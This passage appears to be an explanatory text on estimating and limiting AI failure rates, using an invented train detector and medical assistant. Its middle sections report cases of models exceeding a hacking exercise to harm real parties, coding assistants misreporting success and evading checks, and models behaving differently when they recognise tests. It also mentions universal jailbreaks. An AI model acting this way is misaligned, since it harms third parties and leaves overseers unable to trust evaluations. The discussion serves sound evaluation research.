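Developers can estimate how much they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. In the example of the 10,000 rare kinds, about 99 would turn up exactly once in the first test, so about 1 percent of future obstacles would be of kinds that the test did not contain. The rule does not identify those kinds, and its estimate depends on how people sort obstacles into kinds. Staged scenes and simulations provide more evidence about conditions that experts can foresee. The National Academies warn that it is hard to anticipate how novelty will enter an operating domain, so some evidence can only come from operation.

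### Use that differs from the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for training or testing and those that occur in use. System A may move to a second railway line or get a new camera. System B's users may start pasting in whole medical records instead of typing one question. According to the National Academies, the usual theory of machine learning assumes a single, unchanging distribution of inputs, and such changes break that assumption.

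If the developer knows how large the shift can be, a simple bound limits the damage. Sort the inputs into kinds. Let Q(k) be the share of kind k in the tests, P(k) its share in use, and f(k) the failure rate on that kind, which for now is the same in both. Suppose no kind is more than W times as common in use as in the tests, so that P(k)/Q(k) is never above W. Then

p_use = Σ P(k) · f(k) = Σ [P(k)/Q(k)] · Q(k) · f(k) ≤ W · Σ Q(k) · f(k) = W · p_test

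The failure rate in use is therefore at most W times the rate in the tests. With W = 10, system B's limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, or up to 3,000 failures a day. To restore the limit of 3 in 10,000, the developer would need about 100,000 tests without a failure. The true rate is usually lower than the worst case, which occurs only if all the failures are on kinds of input that are ten times as common in use. In the earlier example, dose questions are 200 times as common in the pharmacy as in the school, so W is 200. The pharmacy's failure rate is only about 100 times as high, because half of the school's failures came from other queries.

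The bound says nothing about kinds that the tests could never contain. For those, Q(k) is zero and no value of W is large enough. If such kinds make up a share u of the inputs in use, the system might fail on every one of them, and the most that anyone can conclude is

p_use ≤ W · p_test + u

Suppose the testers wrote only in English and 1 percent of real queries are in Welsh. With W = 10 for the English queries, the limit rises from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, or 13,000 failures a day. More English tests can lower the 0.3 percent but not the 1 percent added for Welsh queries.

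The assumption that f(k) stays the same can also fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. It then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers to forecast how often each would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of one kind, which the paper calls calculator hacking, but the actual rate was 35.2. At system B's volume, that would mean 352 cases a day instead of the 17 forecast.

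To find the reason, the researchers first ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own period of use and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use. Because the conversations came from the right period, any gap had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as software tools that did not respond as they do in the real product. The researchers then compared old and new conversations within the simulation to isolate the effect of changed queries. If the simulation had reproduced the surroundings perfectly, the largest forecasting error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer who had estimated W correctly would still have made a badly wrong forecast, because the model failed at a different rate on the same queries outside the simulation.

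Even so, this kind of replay is among the best evidence available before release. Williams and colleagues used it to predict whether each misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next, and they were right in 84 percent of cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For forbidden content, they could compare replay with a standard set of difficult prompts. Replay was right in 92 percent of cases and the standard prompts in 54 percent. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

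Measurements taken after release don't have to imitate real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants. In about 2 percent, the assistant seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 percent it evaded checks on its work. For system A, the developer could run the detector on the new line while a human still drives, and compare its output with what the driver saw.

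### One query, many answers

System B's answers vary at random, so each query has some chance of producing a given unwanted behaviour. This chance is called the query's elicitation probability. If it is 1 in 1,000 for a question about painkillers, a tester could easily ask the question 1,000 times and get only good answers. But if 5,000 people ask it each day, about five of them will get the bad answer.

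Randomness in a model's answers does not bias an estimate of its average failure rate if testers pick queries at random from the operating profile and take one answer to each, because this samples both queries and answers in the right proportions. Conclusions about a particular query are less reliable. A developer who sees a bad answer, changes the model and then gets a good answer may not have fixed the problem, since the answer could have changed by chance.

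The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, saw this kind of variation when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were comparable, a tester who stopped after three would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. More runs make such a miss less likely, and are most worthwhile for queries where a single bad answer could do serious harm.

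### People who look for failures

All these calculations assume that inputs arrive without regard to where the system fails, but an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail and reuses them. Suppose an unusual phrasing makes system B give dangerous instructions, and one query in a billion contains it by accident. At a million queries a day, the phrasing appears about once in three years. If someone posts it online, 2,000 people may try it in an afternoon. The model has not changed, and the test result was correct for the old users, but no fixed operating profile describes the new users, and no W chosen in advance is safe.

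Zhou notes that insiders and curious users also experiment, and that harmless queries sometimes resemble attacks by accident. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves for somebody else. People may also adapt to the system without looking for its weaknesses. If residents along system A's line learn that the train always brakes in time, some will cross later than they used to, and the detector will have to detect people at distances that were rare in the tests.

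The effort needed for a successful attack is useful evidence of how well a model resists attackers. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though every system they tested was still open to some form of bypass. A developer can use this result to argue that casual users would give up, but not to calculate a failure rate per query. The argument also soon goes out of date because attackers share what they find, so experts have to repeat their attempts after each change to the model and whenever new methods appear.

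### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also notice signs that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the same round of research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

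If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, clean results mostly describe its behaviour in recognised tests. Suppose system B's model recognised 96 percent of its 10,000 test queries and, in the worst case, its behaviour on those is no evidence of its behaviour in use. That leaves 400 useful tests. With no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.75 percent instead of 0.03 percent, or 7,500 failures a day instead of 300. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no limit, because real queries without the signs that give a test away would be a kind of input that the tests never contained.

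AISI's figure falls far short of establishing the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1 percent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 models with published parameters could tell tests from real use better than chance, though even the best did so only moderately well. Changing how a harmful request was framed had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, raising compliance by up to 30 percentage points in some cases.

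Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

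A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for one of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. Because the error can go in either direction, the developer cannot correct for recognition just by adding a safety margin to the failure rate.

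Bad behaviour still deserves attention when a model recognises that it is being tested. In simulated repeats of the AISI hacking exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often justified attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently if it did not recognise the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often voiced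 awareness of being tested.

A high rate of such remarks matters less if they are equally common in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the two rates and found them similar, except in tests with deliberate attempts to break the safety rules. The replayed conversations of Williams and colleagues also came close to real use on this measure. These comparisons cover only what a model writes down. In a review of Mythos 5.2's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect. To measure the effect, a developer can run the same tasks with and without the signs of a test, then check after release whether the failure rate in use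 matches the rate in the tests without those signs.

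## Setting the acceptable level of risk for a use

A developer cannot tell from test results whether a system is safe enough until somebody has decided how much failure is acceptable. Safety engineers derive this limit from the possible harms. They list what could go wrong, rate how bad each harm is and how often the situation that could cause it arises, and choose a rule for how much harm people should accept. They then divide this allowance among the parts of the system and convert each share into a maximum probability of failure per demand.

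### Listing and rating the harms

System A can miss a person on the track or a lorry stuck on a level crossing. It can also raise false alarms, which cause hard braking. False alarms need a separate limit, because otherwise the developer could meet any limit on missed obstacles with a detector that stops the train all the time.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, rates each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often people are in a situation where a failure would hurt them) and controllability (how well they could still avoid the harm). These ratings are also useful outside cars. If system B states a lethal dose, the severity is as high as it can be, but a user who reads the leaflet in the packet may notice the mistake. If only one user in 100 acts on such an answer, the developer could allow 100 times as many of these answers for the same number of poisonings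 than if every user did. The developer would need good evidence for that figure, because people who have had a year of correct answers may well stop reading the leaflet. Without that evidence, it is safer to count every such answer as a harm.

### Choosing the criterion

An acceptance criterion can be a fixed rate, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Outsiders can check it, and a developer who misses it cannot easily explain the result away. However, the number is hard to justify. Railway engineers have sometimes started from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, which they put at about 2 in 10,000 a year. They then allow a single technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. This keeps the new risk small compared with the risks of ordinary life, but it ignores what the system replaces. The limit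 would rule out a driverless train that fails twice as often as allowed, even if the human drivers on the line fail ten times as often.

That train could run if the criterion were to do no worse than the person or system it replaces. This comparison is easy to explain to the public and doesn't block improvements. But it needs good data about the old arrangement, which are often missing. Collision records, for example, do not show how often a train driver overlooks someone who then steps off the track in time. The developer also has to choose what to compare the system with. An average over all car drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a system could beat the average and still be worse than a sober driver. The choice is even harder for system B, because its users might otherwise have asked a pharmacist, searched the web or guessed.

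British safety law instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer has to take every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an operator runs 500 trains like system A, which together miss 25 obstacles a year, and one miss in five kills somebody. An extra sensor would halve the misses, preventing 2.5 deaths a year. If the operator values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £5 million a year, and a sensor that costs £500,000 a year for the whole fleet is clearly required. If the fleet missed only one obstacle every four years, the same sensor would prevent one death in 40 years. The benefit would be £50,000 a year, a tenth of the cost, and the operator could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

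ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") pushes developers to keep reducing risk, since a measure that is too expensive today may be cheap in five years. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so it could permit a detector that leads to too many deaths if no one can reasonably build a better one. Engineers therefore often combine ALARP with a fixed limit. A system whose risk is above the limit may not run at all, and if the risk is below it, the developer must keep reducing it as long as the cost is reasonable.

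The broadest criterion is whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Doctors accept medicines with occasionally fatal side effects on this basis. Applying it to system B is partly justified, because an assistant that refuses every medical question harms nobody directly but leaves some people without advice they needed. Suppose system B's answers save 200 lives a year by getting people to hospital in time, but cause 20 other people to die. The benefits far outweigh the harm, yet few people would accept the 20 deaths if a cheap filter could prevent them. The people who die are also not the people who benefit, and the estimate of the benefits usually comes from the company that sells the product.

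For both invented systems, a fixed ceiling with ALARP below it is the easiest choice to defend. The other two criteria are still useful for checking the ceiling. A ceiling that would keep out a system far safer than the one in service is probably too strict.

### The target for system A

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a tolerable rate of 10^−7 per hour, or once in ten million hours, for a driverless freight train's detector reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present. The figure comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and its railway counterparts. These standards sort safety functions into four integrity levels, and the figure is the upper limit of level 3, which covers dangerous failure rates from 10^−8 to 10^−7 per hour.

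System A meets one obstacle every ten hours, or 0.1 per hour. If it misses each with probability p, it fails dangerously 0.1 · p times an hour, and the limit requires

p ≤ 10^−7 / 0.1 = 10^−6

The detector may therefore miss at most one obstacle in a million. A detector that misses one in 10,000 fails 100 times too often. The limit depends on how often obstacles occur, so the developer has to measure their frequency on the actual line. If there were an obstacle every hour, the limit would be one miss in ten million obstacles.

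A limit of 10^−7 misses per hour means one miss in about 1,140 years for a single train running continuously. A fleet of 500 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would have one miss every four years. At that rate, the extra sensor in the earlier example cost ten times its benefit. The limit may therefore seem less strict to a regulator considering the country's whole railway than to an engineer considering one train.

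The limit covers only obstacle detection; the brakes and signalling have their own limits. It includes misses caused by dirty lenses and computer faults as well as those caused by the model. If the developer reserves a tenth of the limit for these other causes, 0.9 misses in a million remain for the model. With a second, independent sensor, the model could miss far more, because the limit applies to obstacle detection as a whole.

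Gleirscher and colleagues assume two obstacles or degraded pictures in 24 hours, slightly fewer than for system A. Citing published results, they say that neither ordinary image software nor a neural network yet has an error probability below 2 percent. If each has an error probability of 4 percent, a module that combines the two still misses 0.16 percent of these cases. That is about 1.3 × 10^−4 misses an hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. In their calculation, only a design with three such modules meets the limit, assuming the modules fail independently.

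It is less certain that 10^−7 per hour is the right limit for system A. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train, but system A carries passengers. EU railway rules set design targets by severity: 10^−7 per hour for a technical failure that could directly kill a very small number of people, and 10^−9 for one that could kill many. Missing a pedestrian falls under the first target, but missing a lorry could derail the train and so falls under the second. If one obstacle in 100 is that large, system A meets one every 1,000 hours, and the 10^−9 target again allows it to miss one in a million. If one in ten is that large, it can miss only one large obstacle in ten million. The developer therefore needs to know what share of obstacles are large, as well as how often obstacles appear.

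The next step converts a requirement about obstacles into one about single images, and it is easy to lose the original aim in doing so. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through this step for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The safety analysis sets how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs on those miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them. The car captures many frames of each sign as it approaches, so the engineers also consider how many detections the car needs before it acts and how far away it must begin to brake. The resulting requirement is that the model detect stop signs in the right place in 95 percent of the frames that contain one within 80 metres.

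This requirement is convenient for testing, but it no longer limits the number of missed signs. A model that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame, but always misses the same one, can satisfy it. Frames of the same sign resemble each other, and a sticker or branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. A model can therefore miss a sign in 20 consecutive frames, which would be almost impossible if misses were independent. System A's developer should therefore keep the limit per obstacle and treat any limit per frame as an engineering aid.

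### The target for system B

An assistant's mistakes range from trivial to fatal, so its developer needs several limits. With 1,000,000 queries a day, they might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Allowed on average | Limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A lethal dose for a medicine | 1 a year | 2.7 × 10^−9 |
| Moderate | Advice that causes a treatable injury | 1 a week | 1.4 × 10^−7 |
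| Minor | Wrong opening hours for a pharmacy | 100 a day | 10^−4 |

The severe limit is one divided by the 365 million queries in a year, which is far below what an ordinary test can measure. The 10,000 failure-free queries in the earlier sections put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but that bound is about 110,000 times the limit.

A failure probability of one in a million sounds safe, but at this volume it would produce one severe answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is

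1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

By the same arithmetic, a system that exactly meets the stricter limit has a 63 percent chance of at least one severe answer in any given year and a 26 percent chance of two or more. If "at most one a year" is meant to make a year with any severe answer unusual, say one year in 20, the limit has to fall to about 1.4 × 10^−10 per query.

A user who asks ten questions a day asks 3,650 a year, and at the severe limit has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of receiving a severe answer in that time. If every such answer were fatal, this would just meet the railway engineers' rule for a single technical system. At a rate of one in a million per query, the user's yearly chance of a severe answer would be 1 in 274. A limit on total yearly harms becomes stricter as the service grows, because doubling the number of queries halves the permitted probability per query, but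 a limit on each user's risk stays the same. A developer who expects rapid growth should decide beforehand which of the two limits to keep.

The yearly allowance is easier to apply once the developer divides it among topics. Suppose questions about medicine doses receive half of it, which is one severe answer in two years. If one query in 1,000 concerns doses, there are 365,000 such questions a year, and the limit for each is about 1.4 in a million. Testers could conceivably approach that rate. In a pharmacy chain with the same total volume, where one query in five concerns doses, the limit for each dose question is about 7 in a billion. A developer who applied the 1.4-in-a-million limit to the pharmacy chain would allow 100 severe answers a year instead of the planned half of one.

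### Who is worse off under a good average

A detector can meet a limit on its average miss rate even if one group bears all the risk. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 on system A's line is a person in a wheelchair. The detector could miss one wheelchair user in 1,000, never miss anything else, and still meet the limit of one miss in a million.

Comparing the detector with human drivers does not prevent this. If drivers miss one in 100,000 obstacles of every kind, the detector cuts total misses to a tenth but makes the crossing 100 times more dangerous for people in wheelchairs. They could reasonably object to an announcement that the new train is ten times safer.

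The same can happen with system B if its severe answers cluster in one language. If 1 percent of queries are in Welsh and all the severe answers are to those queries, the risk per Welsh query is 100 times the average. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that the risks of AI are particularly acute for already minoritised groups. Developers often have less data about such groups, so the problem may go unnoticed in the average until someone looks for it.

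A developer can set a separate limit for each group, or require that no group be worse off than before. Both rules are hard to apply, because each group needs enough test cases of its own, which is difficult for small groups, and because people belong to many groups at once, such as wheelchair users at dusk in the rain. It is reasonable to start with groups where there is a known reason to expect trouble, such as those that are rare in the training data or cannot easily get out of the way.

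### What standards and laws require

Standards mostly describe how to set a limit on risk and leave others to choose the number. ISO 21448, a standard for driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, covers acceptance criteria for residual risk in its hazard analysis. ISO (2022) defines such a criterion as one that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and allows it to be a number or a principle such as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). One example uses traffic statistics to derive a reasonable level of one accident per X kilometres, but gives no value for X. Another compares an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping assistant with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "valid societal moral concepts".

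The standard separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target, which is the test result the developer must achieve to argue that the criterion is met. For example, the criterion might be one accident per X kilometres, and the target might be Y hours of test driving without dangerous behaviour. A company that publishes only the target does not tell the public how much risk it accepts.

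For AI in cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) prescribes no fixed method. It also excludes hazard and risk analysis from its scope, leaving them to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. This is sensible, since the people who train a stop-sign detector cannot tell from their data how dangerous a missed sign is. They depend on the vehicle engineers to give them a limit, and on that limit being converted correctly for the detector.

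Gleirscher and colleagues note that current European railway standards do not yet cover driverless trains, and that ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, has no numerical requirements of this kind. They expect official limits for obstacle detection on freight trains to be no stricter than 10^−7 per hour.

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit either. Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't say who judges. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first, and an authority may later disagree. In the text published by the European Commission, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore cannot use a warning label in place of a feasible design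 improvement. The wording also appears stricter than ALARP, because it mentions feasibility and not cost.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. A provider who follows those standards will be presumed to comply, so the committee's choices may matter more in practice than the word "acceptable".

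Article 9 would probably not bind either of the invented systems directly. For some product groups, only a few provisions of the Act apply, and the detailed requirements must come through the rules for the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that machinery has now joined these groups, which already included railway equipment. System A's limit therefore has to come from railway law. System B is a general assistant and would become high-risk only if its provider intended it for a listed use, such as sorting emergency calls by urgency.

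### General-purpose models have few agreed limits

A limit can be set for system A because the train has one task, a known line and a countable number of obstacles. A general-purpose model has none of these. People may use the same model to plan a holiday and to get advice on chemotherapy, and its developer often doesn't know which products other companies have built on it. The worst harms that people fear, such as help with a biological weapon, have no accident record from which to derive a rate. *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

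The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The country has no legislative framework for the most capable models. The AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' voluntary cooperation, but it isn't a regulator. The committee points out that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In the EU, a voluntary 2025 code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to define and justify their own criteria for accepting risk.

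The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A good argument for this is that the people who bear the risk did not choose the company's managers and cannot replace them. But Parliament could hardly set a failure probability for every use of a model, and any figure tied to today's technology would soon be out of date. It seems more workable for public bodies to state how much harm of each severity is tolerable, in deaths or serious injuries a year, and for developers to convert this into limits per query based on their own volume and users, then publish the calculation.

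System B's developer currently has no such figure to start from. The developer chose its limit of one severe answer a year itself, and a competitor with the same number of users could choose one a day. Both could truthfully announce that their assistant meets its acceptance criterion, although the competitor's criterion would allow 365 times as many severe answers.

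## How many representative tests a failure rate needs

System A's detector must miss no more than one obstacle in a million, and system B must give no more than 2.7 severe answers per billion queries. A developer can test either limit directly by running the system on a random sample of the demands it will face and counting the failures. If the developer has planned the test properly, a short formula then gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result.

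### Planning and running the test

The developer first has to define where each demand begins and ends. For system A, a demand begins when an obstacle on the line comes into view and ends at the last moment the train could brake for it. For system B, a query counts as a demand only if it opens a new session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their statistical method for language models to such fresh sessions, because the results of successive tasks depend on each other when a model keeps a memory or works through a long job with tools. For that kind of assistant, it is better to count the whole job as one demand.

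The test demands must then come from the operating profile. System A's developer could mount the camera on trains that people still drive and record every obstacle for a year. System B's developer could draw queries at random from the logs. Blurred recordings and queries that make no sense must stay in the test set, because the system will receive those in use too.

Before the first test, the developer writes down how many demands to test and how many failures to allow. Someone then has to judge each output without relying on the system. To find missed obstacles, for example, the judge needs the driver's report or a second sensor, since a detector that misses a person leaves no record of that person. False alarms are harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a safety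 monitor makes a car brake, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the data recorded before the car braked to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each randomly drawn demand has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs so many demands that a system at the limit would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

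(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, this gives

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3.0 / p

For 99 percent confidence, the 3.0 becomes 4.6. Conversely, after n demands without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0/n, which is how 10,000 queries without a failure gave a bound of 3 in 10,000 for system B.

System A must detect about 3 million obstacles without a miss. A single train would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, to meet that many. A fleet of 500 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would take 12 years. Replaying recordings is much faster. If each encounter takes ten seconds to process, 100 computers can get through 3 million in three and a half days. But a fleet of 500 human-driven trains on the same line would also need 12 years to record 3 million different encounters.

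System B needs about 1.1 billion queries, or three years of its entire traffic, because showing that a failure happens at most once a year always takes three years' worth of demands without a failure. Computers could generate the answers sooner, but a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 10,000 working years.

If the developer allows one failure, the number of demands rises to 4.7/p. A system exactly at the limit would pass a test of that length only 5 percent of the time. The table gives the figures for system A and the chance that a detector with half the permitted miss rate would pass.

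| Misses allowed | Demands needed for 95% confidence | For system A | Chance that a detector with half the permitted miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 3.0 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 4.7 million | 32% |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 7.8 million | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 17.0 million | 77% |

The shortest test allows no misses, so it often fails detectors that are good enough. A detector with half the permitted miss rate fails it nearly four times in five. A developer who expects a detector to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a longer test.

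The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose someone plans a run of 3.0/p demands with no failures, extends it to 4.7/p after a first failure, and extends it again to 6.3/p (the figure for two failures) after a second. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.4 percent of the time. If the developer had chosen any one of these rows in advance and kept to it, the system would pass 5 percent of the time.

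### Tests that count for less than they seem

Suppose system A's developer reports 3 million video frames without a miss, taken from 10,000 encounters. Frames of the same obstacle resemble each other, so extra frames from one encounter add little evidence. If the encounters are the independent units, the bound is 3.0/10,000, or 3 × 10^−4, which is 300 times higher than the 10^−6 calculated from the frame count.

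Encounters can depend on each other too. If the developer recorded all 10,000 in one week, and 2,000 of them show the same track worker in the same orange vest, there are far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. In text, 20 questions about the same medicine leaflet depend on each other in a similar way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe work by Miller at Anthropic that treats such questions as clusters, which usually widens the margin of error.

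A test also loses value when the developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose 100 versions of system B each fail on 5 queries in 10,000, but on different queries. Any one version has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 10,000 test queries without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 49 percent. If one does, a developer who picks it and reports a bound of 3 in 10,000 will understate the true failure rate of 5 in 10,000. The developer can avoid this by setting aside a fresh sample, using it once on the final version and accepting the result.

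Judges can also miss failures. If a judge notices only a share s of them, the bound after n clean tests is 3.0/(s · n). With s at 70 percent, 10,000 clean queries give a bound of 4.3 in 10,000 instead of 3. The developer can estimate s by mixing known failures into the test. If the judge catches all of 100 planted failures, s is at least 97 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the developer can only plant failures that somebody has already recognised. If the assistant and an automatic judge make the same error about a dose, planted examples are unlikely to reveal it.

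If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 1.1 billion answers, people would have 1.1 million false alarms to check. At a minute each, that is about 11 years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could afford.

### Testing each condition separately

A detector that misses no obstacles in testing may still have hardly been tested in some conditions. If only 300 of system A's 3 million obstacles appeared in snow, the upper bound on its miss rate in snow would be 3.0/300, so it could be missing as many as one in 100 obstacles there.

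IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. In four cities, driverless cars from the company Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was relatively small, so the overall figure is of very little use to a resident there.

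A developer can avoid the problem by testing each condition separately and then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. If w_k is the share of condition k in use and b_k is its bound, then

p ≤ Σ w_k · b_k

All the bounds have to hold at once. With three conditions, the developer can allow each bound a 1.67 percent chance of being wrong, which keeps the chance of any error within 5 percent. The bound for n clean tests is then 4.1/n instead of 3.0/n. For system A, the result might look like this:

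| Condition | Share of obstacles | Clean tests | Bound on the miss rate | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 5 million | 0.8 in a million | 0.74 in a million |
| Low sun or dusk | 9% | 2 million | 2.0 in a million | 0.18 in a million |
| Snow | 1% | 0.5 million | 8.2 in a million | 0.08 in a million |

The last column adds up to 1.0 in a million, so the detector meets its limit. Showing this took 7.5 million encounters instead of 3 million, because the sum assumes the worst case in every condition at once. In return, the developer gets a bound for each condition and can see that the bound for snow is ten times weaker than the one for daylight.

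The developer can reuse the bounds when the profile changes. Suppose the train moves to a mountain line where 70 percent of obstacles appear in daylight, 10 percent at dusk and 20 percent in snow. With these shares, the sum is 2.4 in a million, which is above the limit. About 3.2 million more clean encounters in snow would bring it back to the limit. The cruder W bound, which uses only the largest change in any condition's share, gives 20 in a million. Both calculations assume that snow on the mountain line is no harder for the detector than snow on the old line.

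Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of tests a language model needs. They treat broad fields such as law and coding as independent, but count results in one programming language as partial evidence about another. This is reasonable if the model performs similarly on related subjects, but risky where a small change of subject makes it perform worse.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

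The zero-failure rule uses only the test results. An assessor may also know that the developer worked carefully, or that similar systems have run for years without trouble. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge through a prior, which is the probability the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate before the tests. Each test without a failure then shifts probability from high failure rates to low ones.

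Few people could justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is at most 10^−7". Many priors fit this statement, so the assessor finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the tests and reports that confidence.

Suppose the system then handles 1 million demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to claim that its rate is at most 10^−6. In the least favourable prior, the whole 90 percent sits at exactly 10^−7, the value in the permitted range that makes a clean result least likely. The other 10 percent sits just above 10^−6, where the claim is false but a clean result is as likely as it can be. The chance of 1 million clean demands is e^−0.1, or 0.905, at the first rate and e^−1, or 0.368, at the second. By Bayes' rule,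 the confidence in the claim is

(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957

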